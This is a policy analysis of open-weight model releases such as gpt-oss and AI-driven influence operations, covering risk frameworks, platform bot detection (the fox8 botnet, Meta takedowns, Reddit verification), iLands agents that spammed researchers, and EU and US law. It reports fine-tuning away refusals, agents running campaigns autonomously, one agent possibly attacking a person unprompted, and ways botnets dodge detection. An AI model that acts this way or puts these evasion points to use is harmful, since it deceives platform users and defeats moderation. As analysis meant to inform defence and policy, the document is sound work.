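When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Only the Model Spec affects how a downloaded copy behaves, because OpenAI trains its models to follow such rules. An operator can remove that behaviour with further training, as OpenAI's own researchers did with other refusals.

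OpenAI's limits on campaigning don't apply to gpt-oss. Its *Usage policies* (2025) forbid political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and spam on OpenAI's own services, and users who break them can lose access to its systems, according to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms. The smaller gpt-oss model has a separate two-sentence *Usage Policy*, which requires only that users comply with the law. Someone could use gpt-oss to campaign for a candidate, or to promote a frog meme on forty accounts, without breaking that policy as long as the campaign was legal.

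OpenAI's investigations normally start with a user's account, but people can use gpt-oss without an OpenAI account. OpenAI does not offer these models in ChatGPT or through its API, so it has no prompts to examine. It might still catch an operator who also uses ChatGPT, like the user who gave ChatGPT the report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. A company that hosts gpt-oss could look for misuse by its own customers.

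OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements, covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI writes that monitoring after deployment often addresses these risks better than testing a model beforehand, and calls its approach exploratory.

This is sensible for a hosted model, but OpenAI can't monitor a downloaded one, so if it also skips the test, it does nothing about this risk. The gap may be temporary, since OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

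### What one more release adds

The marginal risk of a release is, in principle, the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Some harm is expected even without the release, because people who want to do harm have other tools. If a campaign would go ahead with an older model and do just as well, the new model adds nothing to the harm from that campaign.

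How much gpt-oss helps an agent spread content depends on what its operator would otherwise have used. The advantage of gpt-oss over a hosted model is that no provider can cut it off, but Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models already offered that before August 2025. Compared with those models, gpt-oss could add only better performance or greater convenience.

Better performance helps little when the job is writing captions. Convenience could matter more, because more people can use a model that handles tools well and fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk only by test scores and left out factors such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. That omission may matter little for biology, where an attacker also needs a laboratory, but someone promoting a product may choose whichever model is easiest to install.

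Even so, withholding gpt-oss would have prevented very little automated promotion. The likeliest result is that operators would have used Qwen.

### Why small additions can matter

The strongest objection to this reasoning is that every developer can use it. Suppose each new release increases the number of convincing accounts an operator can run for the same money by 5%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little, but after 20 releases the operator can run about 2.7 times as many accounts as at the start.

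Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any clear jump, and they advise developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk. Developers could do this by measuring every model against the same fixed date, as OpenAI does when it asks whether a risk is new since 2021. The comparison that supported publishing gpt-oss instead used the latest rival models, so its baseline rose with every release.

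The ability to work on a long task without help, which matters for automated promotion, has grown in this way, and no single release is responsible. Models could write a good post years ago, but in August 2025 the fine-tuned gpt-oss still struggled to complete a hacking task. A year later, open models could do much longer tasks, and US officials were describing whole influence campaigns run by agents on such models.

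This ability matters more for opening accounts and building a following than for posting. A model that could do both would add real risk even if its posts were no better. A test would give an agent a simulated social network and compare the audience it gains in a month with the audiences gained by agents on older models. Neither of OpenAI's gpt-oss documents includes such a test.

The objection doesn't show that one developer should hold back alone. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. For biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, OpenAI's framework says the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI discloses the change publicly, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.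 Limits shared by several developers would deal with accumulation better, but they would need a common way of measuring the risk, which doesn't yet exist for persuasion.

### The case for publishing

Much of what outsiders know about promotional agents comes from experiments on open-weight models. The provider of a hosted model could have banned the researchers for running such agents, or changed the model during the experiments. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work inside requires the weights. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims about safety.

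People who defend platforms also benefit from open weights. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open-weight model that sorts content according to a written policy. A small forum could run it to look for coordinated posts without sending its users' messages to another company.

When a model runs locally, nobody else sees the user's prompts. That worries investigators, but the privacy is also a strong argument for publishing weights. A clinic, for example, can use the model while keeping patients' records on its own computers. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3 on OpenAI's test of health conversations, though the company says the model does not replace a doctor. Local models also work where the internet connection is poor.

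The economic evidence is thinner. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of GDP worldwide in the long run. But ordinary software is only a rough guide to AI, and they found few studies of open-weight models. The claim that publishing weights spreads power is easier to support. If only a few companies hold capable models, those companies or their governments decide who may use the models. When Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models abruptly became unavailable in June 2026, their users had no copies they could run instead.

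If earlier models limit the harm that a new release can add, they also limit its benefits, since a clinic could have used Qwen instead of gpt-oss. But a better model helps a clinic or a researcher more than it helps someone posting memes, because an older model already does that work well enough. OpenAI's decision to publish was therefore reasonable on this risk, even though it had not done the test that would have supported the decision.

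### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI that shares OpenAI's main methods. Under it, developers should fine-tune a model as an attacker would, measure the result, and compare it with what is already available. The framework is stricter in some respects. Developers should set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because they can't limit who uses open-weight models, and should periodically review the risk that has built up over successive releases.

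It sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights with ordinary precautions if the risk would still be acceptable after someone removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

Tse and colleagues partly cover influence operations. They list "large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation" among the areas where a model can cross a red line, which makes the subject part of the release decision again after OpenAI had removed it. But they rely on a companion framework to define that line, and do not set out a test of persuasion.

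They don't discuss agents that post on their own. The closest they come is advising developers to repeat the relevant tests when a model's tool use or agent abilities change. They also leave out the risk of people losing control of a model, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

The framework also matches the amount of checking to a model's capability, which suits this kind of misuse poorly. Models that exceed the best hosted ones get the most intensive checks, while those well below them need only simplified evaluation. That makes sense for weapons, where the most capable model is likely to be the most dangerous. But a model that runs on a home computer would usually get only the simplified evaluation, even though it is capable enough to promote a meme, a product or a candidate.

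Staged release may be more useful here. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then opened access more widely and through an API, and published the full weights last. It did this because of dual-use risks, since abilities that help defenders can also help attackers.

A developer worried about influence operations could use the hosted stage to look for accounts running campaigns, which is the monitoring OpenAI prefers to tests. The developer would learn what operators attempt and how well the model works for them while it could still withhold the weights. But operators who knew the weights were coming could wait for them, so finding few campaigns over several months would not prove that the model was safe to publish.

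## How platforms find and limit automated accounts

An agent whose model runs on a private machine still needs accounts on a platform to reach readers. Each account has a registration date, a device that logs in, and a record of what it posts and whom it follows. The accounts leave the same kinds of traces even if the operator switches models, for example from Llama to Qwen.

### The fox8 botnet

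A botnet is a group of automated accounts controlled by one operator. One botnet on Twitter (now X) consisted of about a thousand cryptocurrency bots, which were exposed in 2023 because they posted ChatGPT's refusals. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) named the botnet fox8 after one of the websites it promoted.

Yang and Menczer searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT often used at the time when it refused a request. A bot with no filter would post the refusal like any other text. The phrase appeared in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. The researchers checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written, not to bots.

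Some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and urged visitors to install dubious software. All three sites were registered within two days in February 2023. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites, and those became the fox8 sample. The search would have missed any bots in the network that had never posted the phrase, so the real network may have been larger.

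The researchers found 1,205 tweets of this kind among the bots' recent posts, or about one per account. In 81% of them, ChatGPT refused to write something harmful. A model that never refuses would not have left those clues. Another 12% came from requests that ChatGPT could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter. A downloaded model might still fail in this way, but agent software usually supplies the browser that ChatGPT lacked.

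Yang and Menczer expected operators to start filtering out such phrases and to turn to open models without safeguards. Neither change would have hidden the links to the three websites, but investigators would have needed another reason to look at them.

### What behavioural detection looks for

Detection tools can examine accounts one at a time or compare them with each other. Yang and Menczer tried the first approach on the fox8 bots using Botometer, which scores an account from 0 (human) to 5 (bot) based on more than 1,000 features of its profile, posts and contacts. Nearly all of the bots scored as human. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, many posted stolen selfies, and they mixed their own tweets with replies and re-shares as people do. The researchers thought even an expert would struggle to judge any one account in isolation.

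As a group, the bots looked artificial. Each followed about 13 others in the network and was followed by about 14, with little variation, whereas real people's follower counts differ enormously. For two of the bots, it was also about 12 times as likely that one had replied to the other as it was for two other accounts that had tweeted the ChatGPT phrase.

Unlike outsiders, a platform can also compare how accounts register and which devices they use. Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages that used AI-generated pictures to find victims for gift-card fraud. The operators presented the accounts as based in many countries, but controlled a great many of them from a small number of devices. They also put coded strings in their posts, apparently to track which posts worked.

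Agents may leave similar traces even when no one tells them to coordinate. In the University of Southern California simulation, promoter agents given only their goal mostly re-shared one another's posts, a pattern platforms can look for. An operator could try to stop the accounts from interacting, but accounts that never support each other lose much of the advantage of their numbers.

### Meta's claim that it still works

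In August 2026 Meta wrote that behavioural detection remained effective against influence operations that use AI. Every influence operation in its report had used generative AI in some form, from profile pictures to automated production of text and video. Meta said it found them through their behaviour, technical indicators and the links between accounts.

That is good evidence that AI-written posts do not defeat this kind of detection, but poor evidence of how many networks escape it, because a platform can count only what it catches. Investigators who look for suspicious behaviour will miss networks that don't show it. Totals of removed accounts have the same weakness. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), and that number would rise if Reddit's detection improved or if more bots arrived.

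It would help to know, from an outside source, how many accounts an operator started with. IntelEye's co-founder gave a figure of 10,000 but did not say how many of the unusable accounts the platforms had suspended. A platform could produce its own figure by having a separate team run test accounts and counting how many its systems caught. If the platform published the result, outsiders would learn more than they would from another total of removals.

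Finding a network can also take too long. The Iranian network that posed as American activists had about 79,000 Instagram followers by the time Meta removed it. Removal may not stop a campaign permanently, either. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has reported on since 2022, stopped posting in late January 2026 and resumed in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary's election. The groups behind it now also run several smaller campaigns. Meta attributes this partly to years of pressure from defenders.

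Meta calls the defenders' advantage "real but not permanent" because operators still need people to set up infrastructure and organise campaigns, but agents may eventually take over more of this work. Meta has an interest in describing its defences as effective, so its warning that the advantage is not permanent deserves at least as much weight as its claim that the advantage is real. That claim is most convincing for large networks run cheaply, where hundreds of accounts share devices, links or habits. A handful of carefully run accounts would give Meta much less to compare.

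### The trade in accounts

Some accounts have almost no behaviour to detect. Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts that someone had mass-produced, mostly in Pakistan, and left almost unused. Meta believes the makers were keeping them until they looked old enough to seem legitimate, probably to sell to scammers, but it can't rule out that the makers planned to use them themselves.

Many of the accounts had names that a native Hindi speaker would be very unlikely to choose, apparently because a program had put them together without regard for Hindi naming customs. The accounts' registration data also differed from that of ordinary accounts, and their makers had created them in bursts. Meta could therefore remove them before they had posted anything of substance.

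Nothing indicates that anyone had reserved these accounts for political campaigns, but influence operations buy from similar suppliers. Meta thinks a network it removed in France and Spain got some of its fake profiles from account farms, businesses that produce accounts in bulk. IntelEye also bought its accounts, and the Pakistani stock would have been enough for 57 purchases of the same size.

The supply of fake accounts is therefore a good target for defenders. Removing a warehouse of them raises the price for every future customer, whichever models they use, while removing one campaign's accounts only stops that campaign for a while. Platforms can also remove a warehouse before anyone sees a post from it. This won't stop operators who take over accounts that real people opened, and it gets harder as the account makers learn. A language model could easily suggest more plausible Hindi names,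 but that would not change the bursts or the registration data.

### Why a text detector accuses so many people

A platform could instead test whether a machine wrote the posts, but when bots are rare, even an accurate detector can flag many people by mistake. Suppose that 1% of accounts are bots and that the detector is right 99% of the time about both bots and people. Out of 10,000 accounts, it would catch 99 of the 100 bots and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 people, so half of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

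The result depends heavily on how common bots are. The table keeps the same detector and changes only that.

| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of bots and people, as in the first row, where even a mediocre detector looks useful. Yang and Menczer used a detector from OpenAI to score accounts and chose the cut-off that best separated the fox8 bots from an equal number of people. It did fairly well on that sample, but when they applied it to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it labelled 815 of them, or 41%, as bots.

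They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had written just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen". A second detector, GPTZero, gave almost no chance of machine authorship even to the tweets that identified ChatGPT as their author.

Text detectors and AI models have both changed since 2023, but short posts still contain little evidence of whether AI wrote them. A watermark would be more reliable, but an operator who runs the model privately does not have to keep it. Even a perfect text detector would flag people who use AI to write their own posts. Help Net Security reports that, for this reason, Reddit is focusing on whether a real person is behind an account.

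Platforms can reduce false accusations by combining different kinds of evidence. If a second test were also right 99% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, it would clear about 98 of the 99 people in the example and miss only one of the bots. But a second text detector would probably misjudge the same short posts. A test that checks which accounts share a device is more likely to make different mistakes.

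### Asking for proof of a person

A platform can also ask a suspicious account to prove that a human runs it, instead of closing it. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced such checks on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land (2026). Reddit checks only accounts that show signs of automation, such as unusually rapid posting, and may restrict those that fail. In October X added a "liveness check" meant to test whether a human runs a suspect profile, Hutchinson reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026).

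In *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*, Jacobs lists several kinds of proof that Reddit will accept for human verification, and they establish different things. A passkey is a login key on a phone or other device, which the owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or code. Using one is good evidence that somebody was holding the device, but it doesn't show how many other accounts that person has.

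World ID is meant to prove that each person is counted only once. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* describes how a device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and creates a permanent record. An app on the person's phone can then give a website a cryptographic proof, which need not include a name, that the phone's owner is a unique human.

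If a site allowed one account per World ID, an operator who wanted a thousand accounts would have to find a thousand people willing to lend theirs. Reddit does not require a World ID for every account, and few of its users could provide one. According to Biometric Update's *peaq integrates World ID to enable personhood verification by robots*, about 18 million people had been scanned by August 2026. That is well under 1% of the world's population.

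None of these proofs shows who writes the posts afterwards. A person can pass the check and then let an agent run the account, as Andy Ayrey could have done for Truth Terminal. But the checks can require some human attention for each account, which hinders someone running thousands of bots far more than someone running one.

How much privacy users give up depends on the method. Huffman has promised that the checks will not reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or the user's Reddit activity to the company doing the checks. A passkey fits that promise fairly easily. According to Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, World says its proofs let a service collect and store less personal data. But the user first has to trust World with an iris scan, and an iris can't be replaced like a stolen password. Reddit may also ask for government identity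 documents in places with laws on age or identity checks, including Britain, Australia and some US states, though Huffman says this is not the method Reddit prefers.

These checks burden some people more than others. A football fan may not mind showing their face to a camera, but a dissident whom police teams are already harassing online has good reason to avoid leaving a record. If dissidents stop posting when a check appears, a measure against influence operations will silence some of the people those operations target.

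### Labels for bots that declare themselves

Reddit wants to keep the many automated accounts that do useful work, such as answering routine questions or helping moderators. Since 31 March 2026, it has put an "App" label on the profiles of accounts that use automation in permitted ways. Developers can register their bots, and Reddit notifies the owners of accounts it has identified as automated. Jacobs compares the labels to the "good bot" tags on X.

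Labeling a bot stops readers from mistaking it for a person, but an operator who has bought a thousand fake identities will not register them as bots. Labels still give the platform a simpler rule to enforce. Once operators have an easy way to declare a bot, a moderator can act against an undeclared one without debating whether its posts were harmful or its owner meant well.

The label doesn't limit promotion either. Truth Terminal was openly an AI, and that was a large part of its appeal. A labelled bot could promote a frog meme all day, as long as it followed the site's spam rules.

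This doesn't affect readers' privacy, but it slightly reduces developers' privacy because registration gives Reddit a way to contact a bot's maker, who may have preferred to stay unknown. Reddit also encourages people to keep automated and personal accounts separate. That could be awkward for someone who writes most of their own posts but has a program publish a few, because the label would apply to the whole account.

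### Limits on new accounts

A platform can restrict what an account does in its first days or weeks, or how many accounts one person can open. Many Reddit communities hold back posts from very new accounts. These limits are crude, but they don't require anyone to decide whether a bot runs an account.

The GPT-4chan bots published about 15,000 posts in a day on a forum that required no accounts. If a site limited each new account to five posts a day for its first month, an operator would need 3,000 new accounts to match that, and would have to open them without creating the kind of burst that exposed the Pakistani stock. Moltbook had no limit on registrations, and its 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 owners.

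Waiting periods also explain why someone would store 575,000 unused accounts. Old accounts are worth more than new ones because platforms and readers trust them more. Most of the fox8 bot accounts were over seven years old, although their websites dated from that February, so an age limit would not have stopped them. Age limits work best when a platform also looks for accounts that are left unused as they age.

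Users lose little privacy if the platform only requires them to wait. They lose more if it counts accounts per person, because it then has to link the accounts through a phone number, a device or an identity check. Many people keep a second account for good reasons. Someone asking about an illness or a violent partner may open one because it has no history, and a waiting period would delay an answer they need that day.

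Reddit plans to require people to log in even to read, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Huffman's main reasons include unauthorised copying of the site's content and automated traffic. Agents usually read a discussion before replying, so they would need an account earlier, and Reddit would have more of their behaviour to examine. The rule would also end anonymous browsing for everyone else and let Reddit link what people read to an account.

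### iLands and the trouble for small sites

All these measures work only if an agent uses a platform that can enforce them. In September 2026, thousands of people's agents wrote to strangers directly instead. They came from iLands, a service that opened in July and lets users create an agent with its own identity, memory and goals. iLands had more than 81,000 active agents by 25 September, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026).

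The agents offer services to earn money for the computing they need. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes offers to check an article for $20, point out errors in out-of-print maps and explain what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, estimated he had received about 40 such emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research.

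The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said a review had found no platform instruction or human coordination behind the emails. If so, each agent had probably worked out independently that Sebo was suitable to ask. A limit of one email per agent would not have helped him much. The company added an unsubscribe link and said it was considering limits on how fast agents send messages and ways to stop several agents contacting the same person.

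iLands could make those changes because the agents all ran on its service. Recipients also had a name to search for and a founder to complain to. If the same agents had been running on downloaded models in thousands of homes, each recipient would have had to deal with them separately. Most of the defence would then have fallen to email providers, which already filter ordinary spam.

Several administrators of Mastodon servers received these emails too. Mastodon is a social network made up of many independent servers, often run by volunteers. TecnoAndroid's *iLands* quotes a message from an agent called Ren, which introduced itself as an AI a few days old that wrote short, intimate pieces about real places. Although Ren disclosed that it was an AI, recipients still had to spend time reading its message. At half a minute each, 300 such messages would take a volunteer two and a half hours to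 read, while an agent could write them in minutes.

Small servers also have fewer accounts to compare. A botnet with one account on each of a thousand servers may look like a thousand unrelated newcomers, because no administrator sees more than one of them. Large companies can help by sharing what they find. Meta, for example, publishes technical indicators from the influence operations it removes, which any site can check against its own records, though this takes administrators' time.

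An administrator can instead approve every new member by hand. This works against floods of accounts and needs no iris scans or identity documents. However, it turns away people who won't wait, and it takes up volunteers' time. Money and staff don't always solve the problem either. The relaunched Digg, which had hoped to rival Reddit, shut down its app in early 2026 and said it could not control the bots.

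## Laws on releasing models and running bots

A platform can close an automated account that breaks the platform's rules, even if the person behind it has broken no law. Governments can regulate the developer that publishes a model, the hub that distributes it, the operator who runs it, or the platform that carries its posts. As of December 2026, the European Union has binding rules for developers and platforms. In the United States, laws vary by state, and several federal bills have not passed Congress. Few of these rules apply to a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

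### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These companies must document how they built the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market before that date, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching the duties since 2 August 2026.

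Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties if they let anyone use, change and share the model, and publish its weights with information about its design and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence limited to research doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do. The Apache 2.0 licence on Muse Glimmer should qualify.

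This exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks to examine. Developers that follow the code therefore have to consider persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its main framework, when deciding whether to release a model in Europe.

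A common rule of thumb shows which models the threshold catches:

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Meta trained Llama 3, the likely basis of Truth Terminal, on about 15 trillion tokens. This implies roughly 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the 70-billion-parameter version, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. Most models that fit on a gaming graphics card are even smaller. The Act's toughest duties therefore apply to the largest models, although a much smaller model can run a posting agent.

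### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who changes a general-purpose model can become its provider under the AI Act, but only for the change they made. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. Andy Ayrey's own, larger estimate is that he trained Truth Terminal on about 500 megabytes of text, or perhaps 125 million tokens. A single pass through that text would take around 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 1/40,000 of the amount that would make him a provider. Removing a model's refusals takes similarly little computing, so it would not normally make someone a provider either.

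Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes the opposite approach in a draft statute he has proposed. It would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. Ayrey would then be the developer of Truth Terminal's model, and Yannic Kilcher the developer of GPT-4chan.

Ball's rule holds the person who made the dangerous change responsible, which seems fairer than blaming Meta for what a stranger did with Llama. But it would achieve little if the law's duties applied only to companies with billions of dollars to spend, and a regulator would still have to find the person. The EU's rule spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but under it a model can lose all its safeguards without anyone becoming responsible for the result as a developer.

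### American policy on open weights

No U.S. federal law stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues noted that White House support for American leadership in open-weight models was growing in 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged such releases and left the decision to developers.

Policy has become stricter since then, but it is still mostly voluntary. After an executive order in June, the White House and leading laboratories held talks about voluntary safety standards for new releases, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation and called a later agreement with the companies "morally binding".

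In June 2026, the government used export controls to cut off access to two hosted models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the controls. It could not have cut off access this way to a model whose weights had been published.

Several US states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California has required safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents since January 2026, according to *United States*, an overview by the lawyer Tam. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These laws mainly address catastrophes and apply to companies, so an operator at home has no duties under them.

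Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been less willing to limit these laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

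The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, which covers releasing open weights. Publishing the weights of a model already in use can also count as a "substantial modification". In either case, the developer would have to publish a report, including the results of its risk assessments, no later than the release. The bill would not forbid the release.

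The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who ran an altered copy alone would therefore not be bound, even though the order covered that copy.

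Influence operations would rarely meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe, which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

On 19 November Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, released a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force. The July text would have overridden them. Broadband Breakfast reported that the full revised text was still unpublished at the end of the month.

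Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. An approval rule would matter most for open-weight models, because a regulator could not reverse its decision later. To have that effect, the rule would have to count publishing weights as a release and cover models small enough for an operator to run.

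The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers but does not mention open weights. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

The same bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That might have helped Scott Shambaugh, if the OpenClaw agent attacked him without being told to. It would help much less against a deliberate campaign, because the agent would be doing what its operator intended.

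The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. If the requirement covers those copies, it would prohibit open-weight releases of the models it applies to. Otherwise, it would only require developers to control their own servers.

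A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is clearer. It counts open-source release as deployment and prohibits it unless the developer takes part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The bill's computing threshold is also high enough to exclude ordinary commercial models.

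None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Their majorities improve the prospects for new versions, but Trump could still veto them.

### What the law asks of model hubs

Uploading a model to Hugging Face does not by itself make Hugging Face its provider under the AI Act. As a hosting service, Hugging Face must follow the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires it to let people report illegal content, consider the reports and give reasons when it removes something. A model that does not refuse requests is not illegal in itself, so hubs have no general duty under this law to remove one.

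From January 2027, California law will forbid sites that offer models for download from knowingly making available a generative system that doesn't place the hidden disclosures the state's AI Transparency Act requires in images, video and audio. The law doesn't cover text, so it could apply to a site that distributes an image generator but not to one that distributes only language models.

Even for images, the rule depends on what the hub knows, and Congress could weaken it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a federal draft from June would override parts of the California statute.

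### Disclosure rules for operators

Disclosure rules come closer to covering the person who runs the bots. The AI Act has required several kinds of disclosure since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems meant to interact with people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, without delaying the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

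Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties apply to open-source systems, and they cover users outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. A foreign company running fake news sites for French voters would therefore break the rules if nobody had reviewed the articles. These duties do not apply to anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional capacity.

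California's 2019 bot disclosure law applies to individuals. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is protected from liability, as Truth Terminal's owner would have been. The law covers only public sites with at least ten million American visitors a month. It sets no penalty of its own, so prosecutors have to rely on the state's general unfair competition law.

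An account counts as a bot under this law only if all or nearly all of its posts are "not the result of a person". An operator who glanced at each post before approving it might argue that the account was not a bot, even if a model had written every word.

These duties apply wherever the model runs. An operator in California has to follow the bot law whether the text comes from ChatGPT or from a model downloaded to a laptop, though a breach is harder to prove with the downloaded model. The law also applies to an operator in another country who writes to Californians, but California would have trouble enforcing it there.

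Federal proposals on disclosure are narrower. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that would ban using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud and require disclosure when AI imitates a human in phone calls or text messages. The disclosure rule would not cover posts on a social network. As of February 2026, the bill had not moved past introduction.

American lawmakers have a constitutional reason to keep such rules narrow. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous election leaflets. A law that made everyone disclose how they write their posts would probably face a similar challenge.

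### Fraud, elections and foreign clients

Older laws cover most of the harmful things an operator might do with a bot. In the United States, using the internet to cheat people out of money is wire fraud, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. A Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake consumer reviews, including AI-written ones, since October 2024. It also bans buying or selling fake followers and views to exaggerate somebody's influence for commercial purposes. A company that told a thousand agents to pose as satisfied customers and praise its product would break the rule whichever model it used.

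Election law has more gaps. Foreign nationals may not spend money on American elections, but a citizen who runs political accounts without being paid faces few federal restrictions. People who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign client generally have to register with the Justice Department and label what they distribute. An EU regulation that took full effect in October 2025 requires labels on paid political advertising but doesn't cover unpaid personal opinions.

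Prosecutors may also find it hard to apply laws written for groups of people to agents. Before the 2016 presidential election, Douglass Mackey posted memes that falsely told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly agreed with others to do it. An operator with forty agents can run what looks like a conspiracy without making an agreement with another person.

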